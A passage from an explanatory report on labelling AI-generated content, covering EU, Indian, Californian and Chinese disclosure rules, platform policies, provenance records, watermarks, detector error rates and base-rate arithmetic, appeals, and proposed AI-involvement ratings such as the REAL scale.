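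India's final labelling rules, issued in February 2026, apply to audio and visual material that appears real and portrays people or events in a way viewers could mistake for genuine. Routine editing, such as colour adjustment, is exempt. Large social media companies must ask users to declare material covered by the rules and take technical steps to check their answers. Rijo reports that the IT ministry proposed in October 2025 that labels cover at least 10% of a picture's surface, but the final rules dropped this requirement.

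California's disclosure rules rely on provenance data stored in the file. Its AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to put disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems make, but not in text. From 1 January 2027, an amending law, AB 853, extends duties to large online platforms, including social networks and search engines. They will have to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, let users inspect it, and avoid knowingly removing it. Platforms therefore don't have to judge whether a picture is deceptive, but a fake without provenance data can go unlabelled.

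### What platforms ask creators to label

Platforms set their own rules for creators, and these apply to private users whom the AI Act exempts. Rijsbosch and colleagues compared four platforms' rules in August 2026.

| Platform | What creators must label |
|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, if digitally generated or altered |
| TikTok | AI-generated or significantly edited content with realistic-looking scenes or people |
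| YouTube | Photorealistic content generated or meaningfully altered with AI |
| X | No explicit requirement, though creators can add a label |

The three platforms that require disclosure all base the requirement on whether content looks realistic, but their wording differs from the legal definition and from one another. Instagram's rule leaves out still images, so a user who posts a fake photograph of a politician's arrest doesn't have to disclose it there. X has detailed rules on the misleading synthetic media it prohibits, but removing that material doesn't tell people which of the remaining posts are AI-made.

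Following a platform's labelling rules may not satisfy EU law. The European Commission lets deployers use a platform's labelling tool if it gives a clear notice, and a notice hidden under layers of menus is not clear. Instagram and YouTube show some labels only in a post's description, so a company that relies on one of these could be breaking the law.

Realism is a poor test for deciding which songs to label, because a synthetic song is a real song to anyone listening. In October 2026 YouTube began to label music by how much of it AI had made. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube labels AI-generated music*, quotes the company's test, which is whether a song was "created primarily using generative AI", for example if a model produced both the composition and the vocals. YouTube applies these labels using its own detection tools and help from music partners. The word "primarily" will be hard to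 apply to a song with human lyrics, an AI melody and a human singer, but the test addresses what many listeners object to. YouTube now labels video based on realism and music based on whether AI contributed substantially, which is sensible because people have different reasons for wanting to know.

### Five cases

The choice of rule matters most for ordinary items near the boundary. A rule covering all AI use would label all five items below. The last column assumes a professional published each item in the EU.

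| Item | Realistic or deceptive content only | Substantial AI contributions only | Visible label under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with AI colour correction | No | No | No |
| Realistic face swap in a video | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI-drafted news article, checked by an editor | Not if accurate | Yes | No, if the check was thorough |
| AI-drawn cartoon of a politician | No | Yes | No |
| AI-written product review | Yes, if nobody tried the product | Yes | Usually no |

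**The colour-corrected photograph** needs neither a hidden mark nor a visible label under the Commission's guidelines if the correction is minor. An edit that changes a person's skin colour, or darkens a scene enough to change what it conveys, needs a hidden mark, and also a visible label if the result is a deepfake. Knowing which tool was used isn't enough to decide, because the same slider can make either kind of edit.

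The disclosure rules for **the face swap** depend heavily on who publishes it. An advertising agency must label it. A teenager who posts it for fun does not have to under the AI Act, but the app that made it must still mark the file, and all three platforms with creator rules would require a declaration if the video is realistic. A comedy programme that swaps a minister's face into an absurd scene must also disclose the swap, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the joke. The European Commission allows this only where the satire is evident to viewers. If the item is also meant to inform, the ordinary duty applies.

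A checked article is exempt from the label only if someone with relevant knowledge has examined its substance, including the facts, and a person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publication. A spelling check or a quick approval is not enough. The exemption no longer applies if an AI system substantively rewrites any of the text after the editor signs off. According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), media companies that sign the Code may rely on their existing editorial procedures.

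The argument for this exemption is that readers mainly need someone to answer for errors, and an editor does. But many readers say they also want to know whether AI was used, and without a label they can't tell an article that AI drafted and an editor checked from one a journalist wrote. The AI provider's duty to mark its output has no matching exemption, so the published text may still contain a watermark that the newspaper never mentions. A newspaper that wants to keep its readers' trust might do better to disclose its AI use voluntarily than to have someone else find the watermark.

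**The cartoon** needs no visible label because nobody would mistake a drawing for a recording. The image generator must still mark the file, and China would also require a visible label. A cartoon can mislead in other ways, such as through an invented quotation in the politician's speech bubble, but an AI label would not correct that.

**The product review** fits the EU rules least well. The guidelines give no example of a review, and their closest example is AI-altered text in advertisements and product descriptions. The European Commission places such text outside Article 50(4) unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. By analogy, a review praising a toaster's looks needs no label, but a professional who publishes a review calling the toaster fireproof might have to label it. Ordinary customers don't have to label either kind of review.

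Oddly, the disclosure required depends on the medium. The Commission treats a video in which a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product as a deepfake that needs a full label, but the same praise in text usually needs no label. Buyers mainly want to know whether anyone used the product, and a customer who did may have had AI tidy up an honest opinion. Checking that the reviewer bought the product would help buyers more than an AI label.

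### If nearly everything carries a label

One objection to all these rules is that AI labels will lose their meaning as AI use becomes normal. Tech Policy Press' *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* warns that people may stop paying attention to a tag they see everywhere. The Financial Times' *Is the ‘Made by AI’ label pointless?* reports that some people in the games industry go further, arguing that AI is now so common in game development that disclosing it is meaningless. On Steam, a large online games shop, the number of games disclosing generative AI rose from about 1,000 in April 2024 to more than 11,000, or roughly 9% of the catalogue.

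Information theory offers a way to test part of this objection. It measures information in bits, where one bit is what someone learns from the result of a fair coin toss. If a share *p* of all items carries an accurate yes/no label, then checking an item for the label yields on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

With labels on half of all items, this comes to 1 bit, the maximum. With labels on 95% of them, it falls to about 0.29 bits, because people could have guessed the answer nearly every time. So the objection is right when nearly everything is labeled. But at Steam's 9%, the figure is about 0.44 bits, and it would rise until half of all games carried the label. If players learn little from Steam's disclosures today, the more likely reason is that the disclosures cover everything from coding assistance to characters' voices.

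The average also doesn't show the difference between labelled and unlabelled items. When 95% of items carry a label, seeing one provides only 0.07 bits of information, while seeing an item without one provides 4.3. A missing label is useful, however, only if labelling is nearly complete. Suppose 1,900 of 2,000 items are AI-generated, and a system correctly labels 95% of those and never labels human work. It leaves 95 AI-generated items unlabelled, along with the 100 human ones, so someone who trusts an unlabelled item to be human-made would be wrong almost half the time.

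However, people do not look at a random sample of everything online. AI might make 95% of the cat videos in a feed but only 10% of the footage from a war. Viewers can already see which kind of video they are watching, so a label on the war footage still gives them about 0.47 bits on average. Bits also do not measure how much an answer matters, and learning that one video of a bombing is fake can matter more than learning the origin of a thousand cat videos.

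The objection therefore applies mainly to labelling all AI use. If nearly every creator on a platform uses AI for something, the platform can restore most of the label's information by asking a narrower question, such as whether AI made most of the song or whether the event in the video took place. It could instead label the minority of works made without AI, but creators would then have to prove they hadn't used it, and few files contain evidence of that.

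## Finding out whether AI was involved, and how often the answer is wrong

Every disclosure rule assumes that somebody can find out whether AI was involved. A platform can ask the creator, read a signed record attached to the file, look for a watermark in the content, or run a detector. A positive result from any of these is useful evidence that AI was involved, but the lack of one is often very weak evidence that it wasn't.

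| Evidence | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows | Media it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The creator says they used AI | Almost nothing | All |
| Signed provenance metadata | Who signed the file, what they stated about its origin, and that the file is unchanged since | Nothing, as long as most files have no record | Images, audio, video, and some documents such as PDFs |
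| Watermark | A participating AI tool made or edited some version of the item | Only that no readable mark is there now | Images, audio and video; weak for text, especially short text |
| Detector | The item resembles AI output that the detector can recognise | AI is less likely, by an amount that depends on how much the detector misses | Long English text; images less reliably |

### What creators declare

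Self-declaration works for every medium, and it can cover uses of AI that leave little trace in the finished item, such as research or a discarded draft. Creators who say they used AI are usually telling the truth, because they may lose some of their audience by saying so. But someone who reposts real, embarrassing footage of a politician they support could tick the AI box to make it look fake.

A creator's silence is much weaker evidence, because the creator may be hiding the use of AI, may have forgotten to declare it, or may not know about it. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study for Microsoft, that some photo apps apply AI touch-ups automatically without the user realising. Platforms still depend heavily on declarations. On Instagram and TikTok, where Rijsbosch and colleagues could see who had applied each label, about 40% of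 the labels came from creators.

### Signed records

The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. The standard's records are called Content Credentials.

1. The camera, editing program or AI tool that makes a file writes a list of statements about it, such as which tool made it and what edits followed.
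2. It calculates a hash, which is a short code derived from the file's contents. Almost any change to the file produces a different hash.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret cryptographic key and attaches them to the file.
4. A platform that receives the file checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. It then calculates the hash again and compares the two.

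If the checks succeed, the platform knows that neither the file nor the statements have changed since they were signed. This is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence. It can also support a claim that a photograph is real, because some recent cameras and phones, including the Leica M11-P and Google's Pixel 10, can sign what they capture.

But a valid signature doesn't make the statements accurate. The owner of a laptop can alter the program that writes them, so a record from a personal computer may be intact and still false, whereas an AI company that signs files in its own data centre controls the whole process. The latest version of the C2PA standard grades the security of signers, but Young and colleagues found no settled way of showing these grades to the public. A record also can't establish that a picture shows what its caption claims.

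A missing provenance record currently proves nothing about whether AI was involved. Most files never had one, and others lose theirs, often because platforms strip it at upload. If signed records become common, people may start to distrust real footage without one. Young and colleagues worry about this happening to people who film human rights abuses on whatever phone they have.

### Watermarks

A watermark such as Google's SynthID is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive some handling that strips a file's metadata. The generator makes changes too slight for people to notice, and a matching decoder reads them. Some watermarks carry only a reference number, which a platform can use to find a stored copy of the signed record if the file has lost its own.

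A watermark shows that a participating tool handled some version of the item. It doesn't show whether the file is an exact copy of the tool's output, and some watermarks, such as Meta's Stable Signature, don't show how much AI contributed. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks that exploit this kind of confusion to make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. For example, a real news photograph with one trivial AI edit may carry an accurate watermark, and a crude checker will then report it as AI-generated. A better checker would show the original and outline the edited part, but it needs the signed record to do that.

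The absence of a particular watermark is weak evidence that AI wasn't involved. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined files from ten popular AI tools in September 2026. Six tools had attached C2PA records that a public checker could verify, and only three had embedded SynthID. Young and colleagues expect skilled attackers to be able to remove or undermine every kind of mark, however well a company designs it.

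Watermarks work best when the company that displays an item also controls the tools that made it, or works with the companies that make them. Google's ads are one example. Hutchinson (2026), in *Google adds AI creation disclosure for ads*, reports that Google's SynthID watermark will let it detect and label AI content in ads automatically.

### Detectors for text

A detector works without cooperation from the creator or the AI company. It uses learned patterns to distinguish AI output from human work, and it usually gives a score. Content that scores above some threshold is flagged as AI-generated. A detector can flag human work as AI (a false alarm) or pass AI work as human (a miss).

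The best text detectors now raise very few false alarms on ordinary English prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose AI models that were given a text and a prompt. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but other tests have also found few false alarms. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text should have appeared. A freely available model flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or about 8%, so not all detectors have such low error rates.

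Small tests can make a detector look better than it is. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that the detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022, but a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of passing such a test without an error. Vendors' accuracy claims also warrant caution. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collects several, including 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for an earlier version of Pangram.

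Misses are a bigger problem than these figures suggest, particularly outside English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught 71% of non-English AI text and the free model caught 36%. Mixed authorship is also difficult. In Desai and colleagues' smaller sample of 860 documents, the leading models correctly identified AI prose in roughly 77% to 81% of cases where people supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the text. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as AI prose. Their benchmarks included text that AI had edited very lightly, and in the lightest category of one benchmark, AI had typically changed 2% of the words.

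Accuracy can also drop sharply when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector trained on the version it was checking typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions usually did well too, but they caught just 26.6% of rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Detectors failed when a new version's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. Detectors trained on newer versions could also miss older ones: those trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught almost none of the rewrites by GPT-4.

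Pangram had the same weakness in that study. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The 97% that Desai and colleagues found is consistent with this, because they tested a later version of Pangram and their figure covers texts that AI wrote from scratch. A platform choosing a detector needs to know how well it detects the kind of AI use the platform's rule covers, and to test it again whenever an important new model appears.

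Detectors may eventually help show whether a person or the AI led the work, which readers care about more. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas. On the 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas 97% of the time. Other leading models often failed when a person had written up an AI's ideas in their own words, and Gemini 4 Argon recognised only 30% of these cases. The documents in the full collection averaged 751 words, far more than a typical social media post, so even the good results may not carry over to short comments.

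### Detectors for images, audio and video

Image detectors are much less dependable. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 openly available methods on 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The best was right 75.0% of the time and the worst 37.5%, and most failed on images from modern commercial generators. Young and colleagues think private detectors like Microsoft's could reach about 95% if they know the generator and nobody is trying to fool them. They call that figure speculation, and it comes from the company that built the detectors.

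Pictures on social media are also harder to judge than pictures straight from a generator because platforms compress them and users repost screenshots. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) warns that many standard tests use clean files and may not reflect these changes. In *HEDGE* (2026), most existing detectors called nearly every image real after repeated compression and processing, catching almost no fakes while still passing more than 90% of real images. A few newer methods hold up better, including one that averaged 84.2% across real and fake images in the same test.

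Detectors are also less accurate on images from unfamiliar generators. *REALIS* (2026) scores detectors on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The average score was 0.86 on its ordinary test images and about 0.75 on its "Expert" set, and off-the-shelf detectors scored as low as 0.54.

Detection tools are particularly weak at spotting partly altered pictures, which can be among the most misleading. In tests for The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), most tools missed AI edits to real images. Most also judged as real an altered picture of an arrested woman that the White House had posted. The tools did better with real videos, and all of them recognised that a recording of a reporter was real even though she was reading AI-written text. The New York Times concluded that detectors can help confirm a suspicion but are hard to rely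 on for a definite answer.

False alarm rates vary widely between image detectors. In spring 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran 15 authentic photographs connected with the US–Iran war through five tools, which called them AI-generated 13.33% of the time. PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* reports that ScamAI got six of the 15 wrong, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. Fifteen photographs are too few to show that Hive or Sightengine reliably avoids false alarms, but the tools differed enough that a platform should not choose one based on its advertising.

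### Combining the evidence

Young and colleagues analyzed what happens when a company combines several methods. Besides signed records and watermarks, they considered fingerprints, which are codes computed from an item's content that can match a database entry even after small edits to the item. Fingerprints can produce false matches, so the researchers recommend them for human investigators but not for public labels.

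They assumed favourable conditions, with an AI company creating and signing the file in a secure data centre and using all three methods. They still found 60 possible combinations of results, of which only 20 justified high confidence. All 20 come down to two situations: the signed record is attached and matches the file, or a watermark leads to a stored record that matches it. If the watermark leads to a record that doesn't match, somebody has changed the file since, and the researchers would avoid showing the public that result. (The figure of 20 out of 60 counts kinds of outcome, so it doesn't mean that a platform can verify a third of its pictures.)

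Social media platforms can't limit themselves to those two situations without leaving most AI content unlabelled. A sensible procedure for them would be to:

1. check for a valid signed record;
2. if there is none, look for watermarks and use them to recover a stored record where possible;
3. ask the creator at upload and accept an admission of AI use;
4. run a detector on the remaining items and treat its result as an estimate.

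The platform should also store which of these triggers produced each label, along with the version of any detector it used. Two posts may carry identical labels even though one is based on a signed statement from the AI tool and the other on a score slightly above a threshold. Without that record, a person handling a complaint can't tell how seriously to take the creator's denial. The record also helps if a detector update starts flagging photographs of fog, because the platform can recheck only the labels from that update.

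YouTube lets creators remove labels based on its AI detector, which it announced on 27 May 2026, but not labels based on stronger signals. YouTube notifies creators when it applies a label, and they can usually remove it by answering "No" in the disclosure survey. The detector doesn't replace the duty to disclose, Quartz (2026) reported. According to YouTube's announcement, C2PA metadata makes a label permanent if it shows that the content was entirely AI-generated, so a creator whose file records only a small AI edit may still be able to correct the label.

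A dishonest creator can remove a correct label as easily as an honest one can remove a mistaken label. YouTube's detector is therefore most useful against people who forgot to declare or didn't know the rule. Someone determined to pass off a fake video as real can answer "No", unless a stronger signal or a manual review prevents it. This drawback may be acceptable while outsiders don't know the detector's error rate. Rijsbosch and colleagues see YouTube's approach as a possible answer to mislabelling, for which neither the DSA nor its guidance has rules.

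*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes automatic labels that X presented in November 2026. The labels show how AI contributed to a post and why the system flagged it. Creators can dispute them, and X hopes to train its system on their responses. A specific reason is easier to challenge than a bare "AI" tag. For example, if a photo is labeled as having an AI-replaced sky, the photographer can produce the original picture.

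Training on these replies is riskier, because the people who object are not a random sample of labelled users. Some will be honest photographers, others will be lying, and many wrongly labelled users won't bother to reply. If X treats every objection as correct, it will train the system to miss posts by the people who most want to avoid a label. Someone would have to check a sample of the objections before training.

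Detailed reasons can also help people evade detection. Young and colleagues advise companies not to reveal a detector's confidence scores, because attackers can use them to learn how to get past it. A platform could reasonably tell a creator what kind of evidence it has and which part of the item looks suspicious without revealing the score. Withholding the score may conflict with rules like China's, which require platforms to state how sure they are.

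### What the error rates mean for 10,000 posts

How many of a detector's labels are right depends on both its error rates and the base rate, which is the share of posts that are AI-generated. The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular platform.

Suppose AI made 2,000 of 10,000 posts, a base rate of 20%. A detector that catches 80% of them labels 1,600 correctly and misses 400. If it also wrongly labels 2% of the 8,000 human posts, that adds 160 wrong labels. About 91% of the 1,760 labels are then correct, and about 5% of the 8,240 unlabeled posts are AI-generated.

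The table compares this with two other cases, keeping false alarms at 2% of human posts throughout.

| AI share and share caught | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Labels that are right | Unlabelled posts that are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% AI, 80% caught | 1,600 | 160 | 91% | 5% |
| 2% AI, 80% caught | 160 | 196 | 45% | 0.4% |
| 50% AI, 33% caught | 1,650 | 100 | 94% | 41% |

In the second case the detector is exactly as good as in the first, yet most of its labels are wrong. AI posts are now so rare that the false alarms, although they are only a small percentage of the many human posts, outnumber the AI posts that the detector catches. In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are AI-generated, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of human posts that it wrongly flags, then the share of labels that are right is

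*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

To get back to 91% when only 2% of posts are AI-generated, the platform would have to cut false alarms from 2% to about 0.16%, or roughly one in 600 human posts. The best text detectors already have a lower false alarm rate than that on long English texts. The image detectors NewsGuard tested had a far higher rate when taken together.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. In the second case the detector is right about 9,764 of the 10,000 posts, so its maker could advertise it as 98% accurate. A program that called every post human would also be 98% accurate. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate and the share of AI items caught, and measure both on posts like those on the platform.

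In the third case, labels are right more often than in the other two, but 3,350 AI posts go unlabelled, so a user who takes an unlabelled post for human work will be wrong about two times in five. A platform could therefore truthfully report that 94% of its labels are correct and still leave users badly informed. The 33% in this example comes from a study by Rijsbosch and colleagues, where it is the share of deepfakes in politically or socially risky contexts that carried a platform label. They found only 43 such deepfakes, and the example does not imply that half of any real feed is AI-generated.

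The share of content that is AI-generated also differs within a platform. A detector might produce mostly correct labels on fantasy art and mostly wrong ones on local news photographs, even if its error rates are the same for both. A platform that checks only the average across all content would miss this difference.

### Where to set the threshold

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed, and found very few false alarms when it counted only firm "AI" verdicts. When it also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts, the false-alarm rate rose about tenfold. Differences between products can reflect the same choice of threshold. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026),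 the commercial detector Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text, so a platform that compared only catch rates would overrate it.

Adding more detectors does not avoid the trade-off. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed about a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. When they set the threshold for the 23 detectors as a group, false alarms fell to about the single detector's level, and the group missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

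The right threshold for labelling depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a false label does *k* times as much harm as a missed one, and the platform thinks an item has a probability *q* of being AI-generated. The expected harm is (1 − *q*)*k* if the platform labels the item and *q* if it doesn't, so labelling is better only if *q* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the platform should label anything more likely than not to be AI-generated. If a false label is nine times as bad, the platform should label only items it is more than 90% sure are AI-generated. Because *q* has to account for how common AI-generated content is in the item's category, the same detector score may justify a label in one category and not in another.

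False labels and missed labels harm different people. A false label first harms the creator, who has to prove that the work is their own. It can also harm anyone who needs the item as evidence. NewsGuard warns that people can cite a mistaken detector to dispute a real war photograph. A missed label harms the person the fake depicts and viewers who believe it, and it gives the maker an advantage over creators who disclosed their use of AI. Young and colleagues add that misses become more dangerous as detectors improve, because people will trust a detector more if it is usually right.

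Creators whose posts are wrongly labelled are easy to identify and have a strong reason to complain, while viewers who see AI content without a label usually never find out. A platform that adjusts its labelling threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to set it too high. To find the posts it missed, it needs to check a random sample of unlabelled ones.

A platform can also set different thresholds for different actions. It could privately ask the creator about a post with a moderately high AI-detection score, add a label that the creator can remove if the score is higher, and require stronger evidence or a human decision before restricting a post. For war footage or election content, where wrongly labeling a post and failing to label one can both do serious harm, a person should review the post before it is labeled if there is time.

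### What appeal a creator is owed

Platforms should at least tell creators about a label and what kind of evidence triggered it, and give them a simple way to object. The rest of the appeal process should depend on what the label does. YouTube says a disclosure label alone doesn't affect recommendations or earnings, so letting creators correct most labels themselves is proportionate. If a label reduces a creator's audience, a person should review evidence such as the original camera file or earlier drafts, and decide while the post is still of interest. Creators should be able to challenge even signed records and watermarks, because someone may have attached a false record or a trivial edit may have added the watermark.

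Appeals also need to avoid rewarding false confessions. Under rules announced on 2 December 2026, Meta limits the reach of unlabeled realistic AI content that it detects. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, quotes Meta as saying that creators can regain eligibility for recommendations by disclosing AI use or requesting a review. If the review is slow, a news photographer whose real picture was wrongly flagged may find it quicker to say that AI made it. The picture would then carry a false label, and Meta would record it as a correct detection. Restoring the post's reach during the first review would remove this incentive, although some fakes would get a few extra hours of attention.

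People harmed by a missing label also need a way to request one. Someone who appears in an unlabelled fake should not have to prove which tool made it, since they know whether the event happened but have no access to the file's history. The platform would still have to check each request, because politicians could otherwise get AI labels put on real footage of themselves.

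## Labels, tiers and scores: what the number would mean

A platform that shows either "AI-generated" or nothing leaves out most of what it knows about an item. Governments, companies and researchers have therefore proposed tiers, levels or scores that disclose more. These can represent the probability that AI was involved, the share of the work that AI did, or how much people should trust the item.

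Suppose a reporter uses a chatbot to draft 100 words of a 1,000-word article about bus fares. She tells her editor, who checks every fact. The newspaper is 99% certain that AI was involved, since the reporter has little reason to make that up. If the newspaper publishes an authenticity score out of 100, the score depends on what it measures.

| Quantity | This article | Authenticity score |
|---|---|---|
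| Probability that AI was involved | 99% | 1 |
| Share of the words that came from AI | 10% | 90 |
| How far readers can rely on it | Every fact checked | Close to 100 |

Readers who see a 1 will probably think AI wrote nearly the whole article. Combining the numbers doesn't help. Their average is about 64, but a false rumour typed by hand could also average 64, with 92 for the likelihood that no AI was involved, 100 for human words and 0 for reliability.

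The three quantities also change for different reasons. The probability depends on what the newspaper knows, so it would fall if the reporter said she had confused two articles, even though the text had not changed. The share is a fact about how the article was made, although counting words, ideas or hours of work would give different answers. Trust depends on what the article claims, and it could fall sharply if the bus company produced a different price list.

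### How likely it is that AI was involved

China's labelling rules come closest to reporting a probability. Article 6 of the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) gives platforms three notices to choose from:

1. If the file's metadata marks the item as AI-generated, the platform tells users that it is.
2. If the metadata has no such mark but the uploader declares AI use, the platform tells users that the item might be AI-generated.
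3. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it tells users that it suspects AI.

Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content* calls these tiers confirmed, possible and suspected. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory national standard, records them in the file's metadata as 1, 2 and 3.

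A platform must tell users how sure it is by choosing one of three phrases, based on where the evidence came from. The official text gives no probabilities, and the order of the phrases is odd as a ranking of likelihood. Creators who admit to using AI are usually telling the truth, yet their posts are only labelled "might be". A picture with "AI-generated" printed in one corner is labelled only as suspected if the metadata is gone and the uploader has declared nothing. Metadata puts a post in the top tier even though the standard does not require a digital signature to protect the metadata, so a forger may be able to fake it convincingly.

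The tier also applies to a particular copy of an item. If someone takes a screenshot of a top-tier picture and posts it without a declaration, the screenshot can be in the suspected tier at best.

"Suspected" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability either. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Oxford China Policy Lab, 2026) points out that the national standard sets measurable requirements for labels but none for how accurately platforms must detect AI content. One platform could use the word for items that are 55% likely to be AI-generated and another only for those above 95%. The Lab cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-generated images and 55% on real images with some AI edits, so even one platform's "suspected" labels may be far more reliable for some images than for others.

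Sources disagree on whether platforms have to look for AI content. The Lab reads the rules as requiring active detection, but according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, an official at the Chinese internet regulator says detection is optional, to keep costs manageable. If it is optional, an item without a notice may be one that nobody checked.

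Google may score whole websites for artificially generated content (AGC). In July 2024 the search consultant Juan González Villa found an entry called "racterScores" in leaked documentation for Google Search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Artificially Generated Content AGC Classification Score?* (2024) quotes the entry's description, "Site-level AGC classification score". The name probably refers to Racter, a 1984 program that produced random English prose. The article raises the possibility that the score covered only older kinds of AI text.

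It isn't clear what such a score would measure. The Decoder's *Google might track AI-generated content on websites* interprets it as a probability, so 0.7 would mean a 70% chance that a site relies on AI. But 0.7 might instead be an estimate that AI wrote 70% of the site's pages. The leak also doesn't show whether Google has ever used the score to rank anything. MediaPost's *Google Says Leaked Search Docs Are Real, But Cautions Industry On Context* reports that Google confirmed the documents were real but warned against assumptions based on outdated or incomplete information and declined to explain the details. The entry is weak evidence about Google's practice, but it does illustrate a drawback of secret scores, since a site's owner can't correct a number that nobody outside the company has seen.

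### How much of the work AI did

At the workshops that El Ali and colleagues held on the EU's draft rules, one participant wondered what counts as manipulation and asked, "Is there also a degree to this that is accounted for?" The REAL Rating is meant to express that degree as a single digit from 0 to 5. In *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating*, Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) model it on the car industry's levels of driving automation, which use the same range. They work at Real Good AI, a non-profit, and have put the rating's symbols in the public domain.

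| Level | Name | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Nothing |
| 1 | Automation | Routine refinement, such as spelling checks or cleaning up sound |
| 2 | Brainstorming | Ideas, outlines or summaries of other material, while a person made the final work |
| 3 | Moderate AI | Parts of the work that are not its focus and don't alter its core meaning |
| 4 | Major AI | As much as a human co-author, or something central, or a change to the meaning |
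| 5 | Full AI | All of it, from prompts, even if a person edited the result; also any product in which users interact directly with an AI model |

Creators rate their own work with a decision tree, which they apply separately to the visuals, the audio and the text (including software code). The opening questions include whether the creator consulted a generative model for ideas and whether the source material contained anything synthetic. The answers narrow the rating to either levels 0 and 1 or levels 2 to 5, and further questions determine the exact level. The whole work receives the highest of the three ratings.

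The levels are in order, but they don't measure the percentage of words that came from AI. The article about bus fares could be level 3, 4 or 5 if a chatbot wrote 100 of its 1,000 published words. Adding 100 words of background would probably make it level 3, while adding 100 words that changed the point of the story would make it level 4. If the chatbot had drafted the whole article and the reporter had then rewritten 900 words, it would be level 5, because later editing doesn't lower the rating.

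The ratings can also depend on details that matter little to readers. Correcting grammar with a tool such as Grammarly is level 1, but asking a language model to "lightly edit this paragraph for spelling, grammar, clarity and conciseness" is level 3, even though the results might be identical. A story that a person wrote from an AI-generated plot is level 2, lower than a photograph with a patch of AI-generated sky at its edge. Fang and colleagues found that readers care most about whether the person or the AI led the work, so for text, the scale gives a low rating to one of the things they most want to know about.

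Goumiri and colleagues also want higher levels to signal more risk, meaning more opportunity for bias, invented facts and loss of human control. The number would then represent both AI's contribution and the risk, which don't always rise together. A wholly AI-generated picture of a dragon is level 5 and unlikely to mislead anyone, while a medical leaflet that a person wrote from a chatbot's faulty summary is level 2 and could do real harm. The rating would be clearer if it covered only AI's contribution, which a creator can report without knowing how risky the result is.

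### A game that scores 4

Goumiri and colleagues' clearest example of the rule that the highest level sets the overall rating is a video game. People wrote all its code and made all its 3D models, so both are level 0, but its background music is AI-generated and gets level 4. The game's rating is therefore 4.

Even the 4 for the music is debatable. If the developer generated the music entirely from prompts, the definition of level 5 seems to fit better. Level 3 also seems to fit better than 4 if background music is not a focus of the game. The decision tree has developers rate the audio separately, which is a reason not to use level 3, but a developer who judged the music by its role in the game could honestly choose it.

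A buyer who sees the 4 learns that AI made a major contribution to the sound, the visuals or the text, but not to which of them. Three media with six possible levels each give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, of which 5³ − 4³ = 61 have 4 as their highest level. The game with human code and human models has the same rating as a game in which AI did most of the work on everything. Someone who avoids AI art but doesn't mind AI music would wrongly reject the first game, and couldn't tell from the rating that the second contains AI art.

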